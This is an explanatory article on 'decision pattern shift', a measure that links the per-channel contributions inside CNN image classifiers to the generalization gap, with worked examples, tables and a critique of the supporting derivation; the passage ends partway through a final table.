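# Internal decision patterns and the generalization gap in image classifiers

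## What are the generalization gap and an internal decision pattern?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixels into class scores through many layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic. A classifier usually does worse on new images than on its training images, and that difference is the generalization gap. Most explanations of the gap look at the data, the network's features, its outputs or the training procedure. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed looking at how much each internal feature adds to a class's score, and at whether that breakdown on a new image differs from the typical breakdown on training images.

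Suppose an image classifier is given two photographs of dogs that were not in its training set. It labels a spaniel facing the camera "dog", but labels a terrier curled up asleep with its ears hidden "cat". Anyone can see that the second label is wrong, but we have to examine the network's internal calculations to find out whether the same features produced the "dog" score for both photographs.

Deng and colleagues ran two dog pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, through a ResNet, a common type of image network. The dogs look quite different, but the same small group of features supplied most of the "dog" score in both. For a misclassified test image, they plot a breakdown of the score by feature that differs clearly from the average for its class. These are individual examples, and establishing a general link between such differences and the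 generalization gap requires statistics over many images.

### From pixels to a class score

These networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, that records how strongly one learned visual feature appears at each position. The last convolutional layer matters most here. Deng and colleagues work with 64 channels in that layer for a small ResNet, 512 for VGG16 and 1,536 for GoogLeNet.

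Global average pooling then reduces each channel to one number, its average over all positions. What remains is a short list of activations, one per channel, with no record of where in the picture each feature appeared. A linear classification head turns the list into class scores. For every class it holds one weight per channel, multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. The sum is the logit, the raw score of that class. In the notation of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the logit of class c is

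S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

where F_k is the pooled activation of channel k and w_k^c is the weight that connects it to class c. Many heads also add a constant for each class, the bias. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network has only three channels, which respond to ears, muzzles and grass, and their weights for "dog" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. (Real channels rarely have such clear meanings.) The spaniel photograph gives activations of 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so its "dog" logit is 3.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 4.1. The photograph of the sleeping terrier, whose ears are hidden, gives activations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so its "dog" logit is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.1. Suppose the "cat" logit is 2.1 for both photographs.

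Softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum over all classes, so the probabilities add up to one. With only two classes, the spaniel gets a "dog" probability of 0.88 and the terrier 0.27. The classifier is trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.13 for the spaniel and 1.31 for the terrier. It ranges from near zero for a confident correct answer to very large for a confident wrong one.

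### The gap for a dataset, a class and a single image

For a whole dataset, the generalization gap is the average loss on unseen images minus the average loss on training images. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) uses this form, with a validation set (labelled images held back from training) as the unseen images. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses error rates instead, so a network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 7% of new images has a gap of six percentage points. The two versions can give different results, because a network that is less sure of its correct answers on new images has a higher loss there even if its error rate is the same.

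A dataset gap can hide a large drop in accuracy on a single class. *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (2019) describes classifiers that identify which part of a cell a microscope image shows. On one test set, a classifier recognized 98.9% of the images of early endosomes, a small compartment inside the cell. On another test set, with changed imaging conditions, it recognized only 68.4% of them, while every other class stayed above 97%. Such a drop is easy to notice when there are few classes, but among 1,000 classes of equal size, a 30-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points.

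Hence the class-level gap, the average loss on a class's test images minus the average loss on its training images. The per-sample gap goes down to one picture. Deng and colleagues define it as the loss on a test image minus the average training loss of its class:

ΔL(x) = L(x) − average of L over the training images of the same class

If the average training loss for dogs is 0.05, the spaniel has a per-sample gap of 0.08 and the terrier has one of 1.26. If they were the only two test dogs, the gap for the class would be the average of the two, 0.67. If a cat class with the same number of images has a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.20, its gap is 0.15 and the dataset gap is 0.41. The dataset gap equals the average of the class gaps, weighted by class size, only when the classes have the same proportions in the training and test sets. A per-sample gap can also be negative, since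 a very easy test picture may have a lower loss than the typical training picture. Loss works better than error for single images because the error on one image can only be zero or one.

The per-sample gap is defined for one image and one trained network. *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure* (2023) instead defines the generalization error of a single sample as its expected loss over networks trained on different training sets, which measures how hard the image is for a training method in general. An image could have a low expected loss and still have a large per-sample gap in one particular network.

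### Output, activations and contributions

A network could keep its output, its activations, or each activation's contribution to the output constant from one dog picture to the next. The invented three-channel network shows how one of these can stay constant while another changes.

| Photograph | Activations (ears, muzzle, grass) | Contributions to "dog" | "Dog" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel on a path | 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 4.1 |
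| Spaniel on a lawn | 1.5, 1.0, 5.0 | 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Beagle in profile | 0.5, 3.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 3.0, 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Terrier asleep | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.1 |

Moving the spaniel from the path to the lawn multiplies the grass activation by five, but the contributions barely change because the grass channel has almost no weight for "dog". Someone comparing activations would still report a large internal change. The beagle has exactly the same "dog" logit as the spaniel on the path, but most of its score comes from the muzzle channel, while most of the spaniel's comes from the ears. Someone comparing outputs would report no change.

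Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made both points before the 2026 paper, in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*. The classifier may multiply a large feature value by a small weight, so features alone give a biased picture of what matters. A logit takes the weights into account, but it sums all the products of features and weights into one coarse number. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the individual products, which they call the rationale of a decision.

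Deng and colleagues call the list of contributions to one class's logit a decision pattern. The name makes sense because the contributions add up to the logit, apart from the bias and a constant factor, and the logit is the score used to choose a class. In networks with more elaborate heads, the sum is only approximate. "Decision" here refers only to this arithmetic. They call the plain list of pooled activations, which isn't tied to any class, an activation pattern. Their proposed measure, decision pattern shift (DPS), is one minus the cosine similarity between a test image's decision pattern and the average pattern of its class in training.

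A decision pattern for the correct class can miss errors that come entirely from a rival class, because softmax depends on all the logits. Suppose a picture has the same contributions to "dog" as the spaniel on the path, and hence a "dog" logit of 4.1, but its "cat" logit is 5.1. The probability of "dog" falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, as bad as for the terrier, even though the decision pattern for "dog" is unchanged. For this reason, Chen and colleagues keep the contributions to every class in one table.

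### Unseen images, new domains and new classes

"Generalization" can refer to several different tests. The mildest uses unseen images from the same source as the training images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes this as no shift, meaning that the joint distribution of images and labels, P(X,Y), is the same in training and testing. A gap can still appear, because training fits the weights to a finite sample of images, including patterns that occur in that sample only by chance. In the standard theory, the average training loss approaches the expected loss on new images as the number of training images grows.

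In a domain shift, the pictures look different but the classes stay the same. Tamang and colleagues use the term covariate shift for a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), unchanged. In their example, a network is trained on dogs sitting in front of grass and tested on a dog wearing a raincoat against a dark background. Domain generalization researchers try to build models that can handle such shifts without seeing the new domain in advance. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to recognize dogs from cartoons, sketches and paintings and then has to recognize them in photographs. Chen and colleagues use PACS, a common benchmark of 9,991 images in seven classes, drawn from photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They train on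 three of these domains and test on the fourth.

New-class transfer changes the classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, study the usual method, in which the engineer keeps the trained layers up to the pooled features and replaces the old head with a new linear head trained on a few examples of the new classes. Success shows that the features are useful, but it is only indirect evidence about decision patterns, because a contribution needs a weight towards a class, and a new class has no such weight until the engineer trains the new head. The original training also provides no average pattern or average loss for the new classes to compare with.

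Tamang and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" for cases like showing a fox to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. The head has no "fox" logit, so every possible answer is wrong, and neither the per-sample gap nor the decision pattern for the correct class is defined.

### Correlation over images and over models

Claims that one quantity tracks another usually come as a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r, the one Deng and colleagues report, measures how closely paired values follow a straight line:

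r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x could be the shift of an image and y its gap, with x̄ and ȳ their averages. The correlation r ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance in y that a fitted straight line explains, so an r of 0.8 leaves 36% unexplained.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. One such measure is Kendall's tau, which *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) explains at length. It compares every pair of items, counting +1 if the item with the higher x also has the higher y and −1 if it has the lower y, and tau is the average. If four images have shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0, the order matches perfectly and tau is 1. Pearson's r is only about 0.83, because the last point lies far off any straight line through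 the others.

What each point represents matters just as much. If each point is a test image given to the same trained network, the correlation shows whether the shift identifies the images on which that network does badly. Each point can also be a whole trained network, with its average shift and overall gap, in which case the correlation shows whether the shift identifies the networks that generalize badly. A strong correlation across images does not guarantee one across networks. Suppose network A has three images with shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, while network B has shifts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and gaps of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Within each network, r is exactly 1. Yet B has the larger average shift (0.5 against 0.2) and the smaller average gap (0.25 against 0.4), so choosing the network with the smaller shift would mean choosing the one that generalizes worse.

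Real networks have this kind of structure too. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) compared models image by image and found images on which more accurate models do worse. For one picture of a Dalmatian with a soccer ball, only the more accurate models gave the ball much probability, which left less for "Dalmatian". The researchers also assembled a set of 1,000 images on which accuracy fell by nearly 20% as ordinary CIFAR-10 test accuracy rose by 20%.

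When models are compared, a measure can correlate with the gap without having anything to do with generalization, because a training setting can change both. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks while varying seven settings, such as depth and batch size, and ranked over 40 measures by how well they predicted the gap. To check for this problem, they considered a measure that depends only on a network's depth and is otherwise random. Its tau was 0.362 over all the networks, but only 0.11 when they compared networks that differed in one setting at a time and averaged over the settings. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020) repeats the study's warning that such accidental correlations are more likely in small collections of models.

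Deng and colleagues plot three sets of graphs, in which each point is an image, a class, or a pair of a dataset and a network type. Each graph of images uses a single network. In the graph of pairs, both the dataset and the network vary, so a harder dataset could raise both the average shift and the gap, much as depth did for the useless measure.

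## How is a shift in decision patterns measured?

Measuring the shift for a test image requires a trained network, its training images and the test image's correct label. Deng and colleagues run the image through the network and record the activations of every channel in the last convolutional layer. They then compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each activation, which is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation changes. If the gradient is 0.5 at some position in a channel's grid, raising the activation there by a small amount raises the logit by half that amount.

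Each channel now has a grid of activations and a grid of gradients. Deng and colleagues average each grid over its positions and multiply the two averages to get the channel's contribution. For class c, channel k and a grid with Z positions,

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k

p_k^c = α_k^c F_k

where A_ij^k is the activation in row i and column j, F_k is the average activation and S_c is the logit. The decision pattern is the list of these contributions over all channels. The averaged gradient α_k^c comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a widely used method for drawing heat maps of the image regions behind a classification.

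Deng and colleagues next build a reference for each class by computing the pattern of every training image in the class, dividing each pattern by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and averaging the results. Without the division, images with large logits would dominate the average. Suppose a class has two training images with patterns (8, 6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their plain average is (4.3, 3.4, 0), which points in almost the same direction as the first pattern. After scaling, the patterns are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and their average, (0.7, 0.7, 0), lies halfway between them.

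With p(x) for the pattern of a test image x and p̄ for the class-mean pattern, the shift is

DPS(x) = 1 − p(x)·p̄ / ( ‖p(x)‖ ‖p̄‖ )

The fraction is the cosine similarity. Its numerator is the sum of the channel-by-channel products of the two patterns, and its denominator is the product of their lengths. DPS is 0 when the contributions have the same proportions as in the class mean, and 1 when the two patterns are at right angles, for example when they share no active channels. It is 2 when the patterns point in opposite directions, which requires negative contributions. The class-level shift is the average DPS over the test images of a class, and the dataset-level shift is the average over all test images, so classes with more test images count for more.

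### The linear head

For a network with global average pooling and a linear head, the gradients are easy to work out by hand. Raising one activation in channel k by one unit raises the channel's average by 1/Z, and the head multiplies that average by its weight w_k^c. The gradient is therefore w_k^c/Z at every position, and so is its average. With a weight of 2 and a grid of 7 by 7 positions, for example, it is 2/49, or about 0.04. Hence

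p_k^c = w_k^c F_k / Z

and the contributions of all channels add up to (S_c − b_c)/Z, where b_c is the bias of the class. The factor 1/Z is the same for every channel, so it disappears when we scale the pattern to unit length. The bias is the same for every image of the class and can't distinguish a test image from a training image.

*Grad-CAM* proves this equality between averaged gradient and head weight. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) derives it again and lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks with this kind of head. That list includes two of the three network families that Deng and colleagues tested.

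There is also little room for disagreement about the right breakdown here. A standard method, Gradient × Input, divides an output among its inputs by multiplying each input by the output's gradient with respect to it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any breakdown satisfying three common requirements, including that the parts add up to the whole, equals Gradient × Input plus a remainder. For a linear function the remainder is zero, so every method that meets the requirements gives the same contributions.

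### An example with three images

This example again uses a network with an ear, a muzzle and a grass channel, but the "dog" weights are now 2, 1 and 0.5. The class-mean pattern for dogs points in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), so training dogs get somewhat more of their score from ears than from muzzles and none from grass. The table leaves out the factor 1/Z and the bias.

| Image | Activations | Decision pattern | Logit | Pattern at unit length | Cosine | DPS |
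|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 4, 0 | 3, 4, 0 | 7 | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| B | 0, 3, 8 | 0, 3, 4 | 7 | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For image A, the contributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3, 1 × 4 = 4 and 0.5 × 0 = 0. This pattern has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so scaling it to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosine with the class mean is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the shift is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The muzzle contributes a little more than usual, but the score still comes from the usual channels.

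Image B has the same logit as A, but more than half of it comes from grass, a channel that contributes nothing on average in the training images of dogs. Only the muzzle channel is nonzero in both B and the class mean, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Every feature in image C is faint, as in a dark photograph. C's logit is a tenth of A's, but its shift is zero because the ear and muzzle contributions are in the same 4 to 3 ratio as in the class mean. Scaling removes the size of a pattern, so DPS depends only on its direction.

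The average for the three images is 0.68/3, or about 0.23, and nearly all of it comes from B. Three images with a shift of 0.23 each would give the same class-level value, so the average can't distinguish a large shift in one image from a smaller shift across the whole class.

### Decision patterns and heat maps

A decision pattern and a Grad-CAM heat map both start from each channel's activation grid multiplied by that channel's averaged gradient. Grad-CAM then adds up the channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero, which gives a map of where the evidence for the class lies in the picture. Deng and colleagues instead average over positions within each channel, which gives a list of the features the network relies on. They keep the negative contributions, which count against the class.

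Suppose that the last convolutional layer has only two positions, left and right, and that the dog in image A stands on the left.

| Channel | Left | Right | Average (decision pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Muzzle | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of channels (heat map) | 14 | 0 | |

If the dog in image A stood on the right and every channel responded just as strongly, the heat map would change from (14, 0) to (0, 14), but the pattern would stay at (3, 4, 0). Image B could have values of 6 for the muzzle and 8 for grass, both on the left. Its heat map would then be (14, 0), the same as A's, although its shift is 0.64 and A's is 0.04.

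Deng and colleagues found the first of these situations in real images. The two CIFAR-10 dog images with very similar decision patterns had clearly different heat maps, and they conclude that heat maps alone are an unreliable sign of whether a network reasons in the same way about two images. That seems right, though heat maps should differ when the dogs are in different places. The decision pattern leaves out position, which does no harm as long as the head also discards it, as a head with average pooling does.

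### Nonlinear heads

The original VGG16 has no average pooling before its head. Its last feature maps go into three fully connected layers, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) between layers. The logit is therefore not a weighted sum of channel averages, and Deng and colleagues describe the pattern in such networks as a first-order local approximation. They do not state which head their VGG16 had. Some versions, especially those for small images, have a single linear layer instead, and for those the breakdown would be closer to exact.

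"First-order" refers to the straight-line part of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line plus corrections for curvature. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that Gradient × Input is the first-order part of the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for an input of zero. The line has the correct slope at the image itself, but the slope may change between there and zero activation.

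Suppose a unit in the head adds the ear activation to the logit, up to a maximum of 5. At an activation of 4, the gradient is 1 and the contribution is 4. At an activation of 6, the gradient is 0, so the contribution is 0, even though the ears now add 5 to the logit. A dog image with slightly clearer ears would therefore lose the ear channel from its pattern and could get a large shift.

Channels that work together cause a different error. A unit might sum the ear and muzzle activations, subtract 4, pass the result through a ReLU, and add the output to the logit. When both activations are 3, the unit adds 2 to the logit and both gradients are 1. The contributions are then 3 and 3, which add up to 6 instead of 2. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, handle such cases by adding second-order terms, some for single features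 and some for pairs. They recommend assigning each pair's terms only to the two features involved. Because ReLU networks have kinks where a Taylor expansion doesn't strictly apply, they analyze a smooth substitute. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, builds second-order terms into the channel weights of a heat-map method. According to *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022), these corrections make an explanation more accurate but less concise, and they require considerably more computation.

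*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) avoids relying on the slope at a single point by averaging the gradients over a series of inputs between a baseline image and the actual one. We can apply the same idea directly to the ear channel with the ceiling of 5. Between activations of 0 and 6, the gradient is 1 for five sixths of the way and 0 for the rest. Its average is therefore 5/6, which gives the correct contribution of 6 × 5/6 = 5. Ablation-CAM, as described in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), sets one channel to zero and measures how far the class score drops. This also gives 5 for the ears, but it requires a separate run of the head for each channel. With a linear head, the drop is exactly w_k^c F_k.

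### Averaging over positions

A head that treats positions differently introduces a further error, even if it is linear. Deng and colleagues multiply a channel's average gradient by its average activation, but the channel's actual effect depends on the product of gradient and activation at each position. Suppose a channel has gradients of 1 on the left and −1 on the right. An activation of 4 on the left adds 4 to the logit, and the same activation on the right subtracts 4. The average gradient is zero, so their method calculates a contribution of zero in both cases.

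Draelos and Carin identified this problem in Grad-CAM and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations position by position before adding up the channels. They proved that HiResCAM reproduces the class score calculation for networks that end in one fully connected layer, but gave no such guarantee for networks with several. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) likewise reports that Grad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom when gradients vary across positions. Under this axiom, an input with no effect on the output should get no credit.

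Grad-CAM heat maps can highlight parts of an image that the network can't use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows this with a network much like VGG16, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some weights in the first fully connected layer were fixed at zero before training, so the bottom 24% of the image couldn't affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, against 71.5% for the same network without this restriction. The heat maps were then tested on 200 images made with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. Grad-CAM placed about 22% of its heat map, measured by the map's length as a vector, in the invisible part, while HiResCAM placed nothing there.

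These experiments concern heat maps, but the same problem applies to decision patterns, because a channel's average activation includes the rows that the head never uses. Changing the animal at the bottom of the picture would therefore change these averages and the decision pattern without changing any logit. An ordinary VGG16 has no such block, so the error is probably smaller, but its head can still weight the top and bottom of the picture very differently.

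Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, proposed channel weights that would correct this error. They average the gradients, weighting each by the channel's activation at that position, so a gradient counts only where the channel is active. Multiplying this weighted average by the average activation gives the sum of the position-by-position products, up to a constant. In the example with gradients of 1 and −1, the contribution would be positive for an activation on the left and negative for one on the right. Deng and colleagues note that other attribution methods could replace their gradient formula, but report results only for that formula.

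Some evidence suggests that the channels still carry useful information in VGG16. In a test on 3,000 ImageNet images, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) switched off the channels that supported the network's prediction and scored Grad-CAM's explanations again. The score fell to 39% of its original value for VGG16 and 43% for ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels left it at about 99.5%, averaged over the methods tested. Grad-CAM's explanations therefore depend on the channels behind the prediction in both networks, and VGG16 looks no worse than ResNet50. However, the test scores whole explanations and doesn't check whether each channel's contribution is the right size. A simple check would be to measure how closely the contributions in VGG16 add up to the logit, but Deng and colleagues give no figures for this.

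### Similarity within and between classes

A class-mean pattern is a sensible reference only if images of the same class have similar patterns. To check this, Deng and colleagues average the cosine similarity over every pair of images in a class and call the result intra-class consistency. To measure similarity between classes, they compare each class's mean pattern with that of every other class and keep the highest cosine similarity, which is a stricter test than averaging over all the other classes.

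They computed both figures for decision patterns and for activation patterns on four collections of photographs. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 100 and 200 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Within class, activation | Within class, decision | Nearest class, activation | Nearest class, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.973 | 0.542 | 0.109 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.810 | 0.925 | 0.710 | 0.548 |
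| ResNet | TinyImageNet | 0.776 | 0.938 | 0.450 | 0.323 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 0.875 | 0.960 | 0.551 | 0.307 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.422 | 0.259 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.577 |
| VGG16 | TinyImageNet | 0.586 | 0.845 | 0.463 | 0.492 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.722 | 0.835 | 0.520 | 0.415 |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.394 | 0.189 |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.917 | 0.980 | 0.470 | 0.268 |
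| GoogLeNet | TinyImageNet | 0.823 | 0.934 | 0.652 | 0.377 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.810 | 0.929 | 0.664 | 0.381 |

Decision patterns are more consistent within classes than activation patterns in all twelve rows, and they separate classes better in eleven. The exception is VGG16 on TinyImageNet, where the similarity to the nearest class is 0.492 for decision patterns and 0.463 for activation patterns. Deng and colleagues report that similarity is typically above 0.9 within classes and below 0.5 between them. However, within-class similarity is below 0.9 for VGG16 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and between-class similarity is above 0.5 for both ResNet and VGG16 on CIFAR-100.

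VGG16 has the lowest within-class values in the table on the two datasets with larger pictures and the highest on the two CIFAR datasets. At least part of the cause of the low values must lie in the features, because VGG16's activation patterns, which are computed without the head, are also unusually inconsistent on the two larger-picture datasets. A nonlinear head could explain the rest, since ResNet and GoogLeNet stay above 0.92 on every dataset.

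Some of the advantage over activation patterns follows from the definition. All patterns within a class use the same weights (exactly the same if the head is linear), so channels with small weights barely affect the comparison. In the earlier example of the spaniel on the path and on the lawn, the cosine similarity is 0.75 between the activations and 0.99 between the contributions. This part of the advantage is legitimate because the measure is meant to suppress such irrelevant variation.

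The comparison between classes is harder to interpret because the patterns of two classes use different weights. Suppose the average dog and the average cat both have activations of (1, 1, 1), and the weights are (2, 1, 0.5) for "dog" and (0.5, 1, 2) for "cat". The activation patterns are identical, with a cosine of 1, but the cosine between the decision patterns is only 3/5.25, or 0.57. The network could not tell these two animals apart, yet their decision patterns would look fairly distinct. Low similarity between classes therefore partly reflects differences between the rows of weights in the head, and the table doesn't show how much.

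The within-class figures also show that DPS is above zero even for training images. For a large class, the average cosine between a training image and its class mean is the square root of the average cosine between pairs of training images. Deng and colleagues do not say whether the table describes training or test images. If it describes training images, their average DPS is about 0.01 for ResNet on CIFAR-10 and about 0.09 for VGG16 on ImageNet. The generalization gap subtracts the training loss, but DPS does not subtract the training images' average. Test images from VGG16's ImageNet classes could therefore have an average DPS of about 0.09 even if their patterns were distributed exactly like those of the training images.

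## Why would the shift rise with the loss, and how much of the link is built in?

Deng and colleagues support the link between shift and loss with a short derivation. They approximate a test image's loss near a typical training value, then rewrite the result in terms of channel contributions.

### From the loss to the contributions

The loss is L = −log P_c, where P_c is the probability of the correct class c. Deng and colleagues hold the logits of the other classes fixed and vary only the correct class's logit, S_c. The first two derivatives of the loss are then

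∂L/∂S_c = P_c − 1

∂²L/∂S_c² = P_c (1 − P_c)

Let S̄_c be the mean logit of the class over its training images, and P̄_c the probability at that logit. A second-order Taylor expansion around S̄_c gives

L(x) ≈ −log P̄_c − (1 − P̄_c)(S_c − S̄_c) + ½ P̄_c (1 − P̄_c)(S_c − S̄_c)²

The first term is the loss at the mean logit, which is the same for every image of the class. The second is linear and adds 1 − P̄_c to the loss for each unit by which the logit falls below the mean. The third accounts for curvature and adds to the loss whether the logit is above or below the mean.

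Deng and colleagues then replace the logit difference with a sum over channels:

S_c − S̄_c ≈ Σ_k (p_k − p̄_k)

Here p_k is the contribution of channel k in the test image and p̄_k is its average in training. The loss now depends on how far the sum of the contributions is from its training average. To get the per-sample gap, we subtract the class's average training loss, which is usually larger than −log P̄_c because the loss curve bends upwards. For example, suppose there is one rival class with a logit of 5, and the true class's logit is 5 for half the training images and 14.2 for the other half. The average loss is then 0.35, but the loss at the mean logit of 9.6 is 0.01. This difference is the same for every image of the class, so it doesn't affect the argument.

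The last step needs two corrections. First, the bias cancels in the difference, but the factor 1/Z from the linear head remains, so on a 7 by 7 grid a summed departure of 0.1 corresponds to a logit difference of 4.9. This factor changes the slope of the line but keeps it straight. Second, the average pattern must be a plain average of the contributions, not the scaled average used as the reference in DPS. In the three-channel example, the entries of the scaled average add up to at most 1.4, however large the dogs' logits are.

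Holding the other logits fixed matters more. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) gives the derivatives of the loss for all logits. For a rival class, the slope is that class's probability, and the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − P_c. The loss is therefore at least as sensitive to the correct logit as to any single rival's logit, which is why Deng and colleagues say they single out the correct one. With only one serious rival, though, the two slopes are equal in size, so the rival-class errors that a "dog" pattern misses can raise the loss as much as a low "dog" logit.

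### How far the straight line reaches

Deng and colleagues point out that the coefficient of the quadratic term is never above 0.125, and conclude that the linear term dominates for modest logit differences. The bound is correct, but it leaves out that the linear coefficient also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Both terms contain the factor 1 − P̄_c. Dividing one by the other shows that the linear term is the larger one only while

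|S_c − S̄_c| < 2 / P̄_c

The linear term is larger than the quadratic one for differences of up to 4 logit units at a mean probability of 0.5, but only up to about 2 at 0.99. A well-trained network's mean probability is usually near 0.99 on its training images. There, the difference must be below about 0.4 for the linear term to be at least five times as large as the quadratic one.

The mean probability in the next table is 0.99, which corresponds to a mean "dog" logit of about 9.6 if the only other logit is 5.

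| Drop in the "dog" logit | Loss from the linear expansion | Loss with the quadratic term | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 8.9 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 4.31 |

For a drop of 5, the second-order expansion gives a fifth of the true loss because the loss curve is almost flat around a confident prediction. *DLCFT* (2022) shows that every second derivative of the cross-entropy loss goes to zero there, so the expansion has almost no slope or curvature to extrapolate from. The real curve bends where the correct and rival logits are about equal. Beyond that point, each further drop of one logit unit adds almost one unit of loss, a hundred times the slope at the mean. The approximation is worst for misclassified images, which usually account for much of the gap.

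Even without any approximation, the loss always rises as the correct class's logit falls if the other logits are fixed, so the summed contributions rank the images of a class correctly by loss. However, the derivation does not show that the relationship is linear over the range of losses in a test set.

### A sum and an angle

DPS depends on the angle between patterns, not on the sum of the contributions. Adding a single rival logit of 5 to the earlier three-image example shows how much the angle and the sum can differ.

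| Image | Contributions (ears, muzzle, grass) | Logit | Loss | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 0 | 7 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| B | 0, 3, 4 | 7 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.7 | 4.31 | 0.00 |

Images A and B have the same loss, but B's shift is sixteen times as large. Image C has by far the highest loss and no shift. Each logit is the length of the pattern times the sum of its entries after the pattern is scaled to unit length. That sum is 1.4 for all three images, so the logits are 5 × 1.4, 5 × 1.4 and 0.5 × 1.4. C's loss is high only because its pattern is short, and DPS does not depend on length. B's pattern has shifted because grass has replaced ears, but the sum is unchanged.

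Even close to the class mean, where the expansion is accurate, the shift can rise while the loss falls. For example, a typical dog with contributions of 5.5 from the ears, 4.1 from the muzzle and none from grass has a logit of 9.6 and a loss of 0.010. If the ears contribute one unit less, DPS rises to 0.005 and the loss rises to 0.027. If they contribute one unit more, DPS still rises, to 0.003, but the loss falls to 0.004.

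DPS is never negative, and for small departures it grows with the square of the part of the departure perpendicular to the class mean. The linear term in the loss is proportional to the departure, so it changes sign when the departure reverses. Where the linear approximation is good, the derivation therefore doesn't predict a linear relationship between DPS and the gap.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the angle and the sum are different quantities. They write that the two typically rise and fall together once the patterns are normalized, and that the relation is approximately linear in the cases they studied. The derivation doesn't prove this. The main evidence for it is the measured correlation between DPS and the gap, so the derivation can't independently support that correlation.

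### Why the two may still move together

The counterexamples are extreme, and common things that make an image difficult may well change both the sum and the angle. For example, something might gradually hide the typical dog's ears.

| Contribution of the ears | Logit | Loss | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (fully visible) | 9.6 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2.75 | 6.85 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
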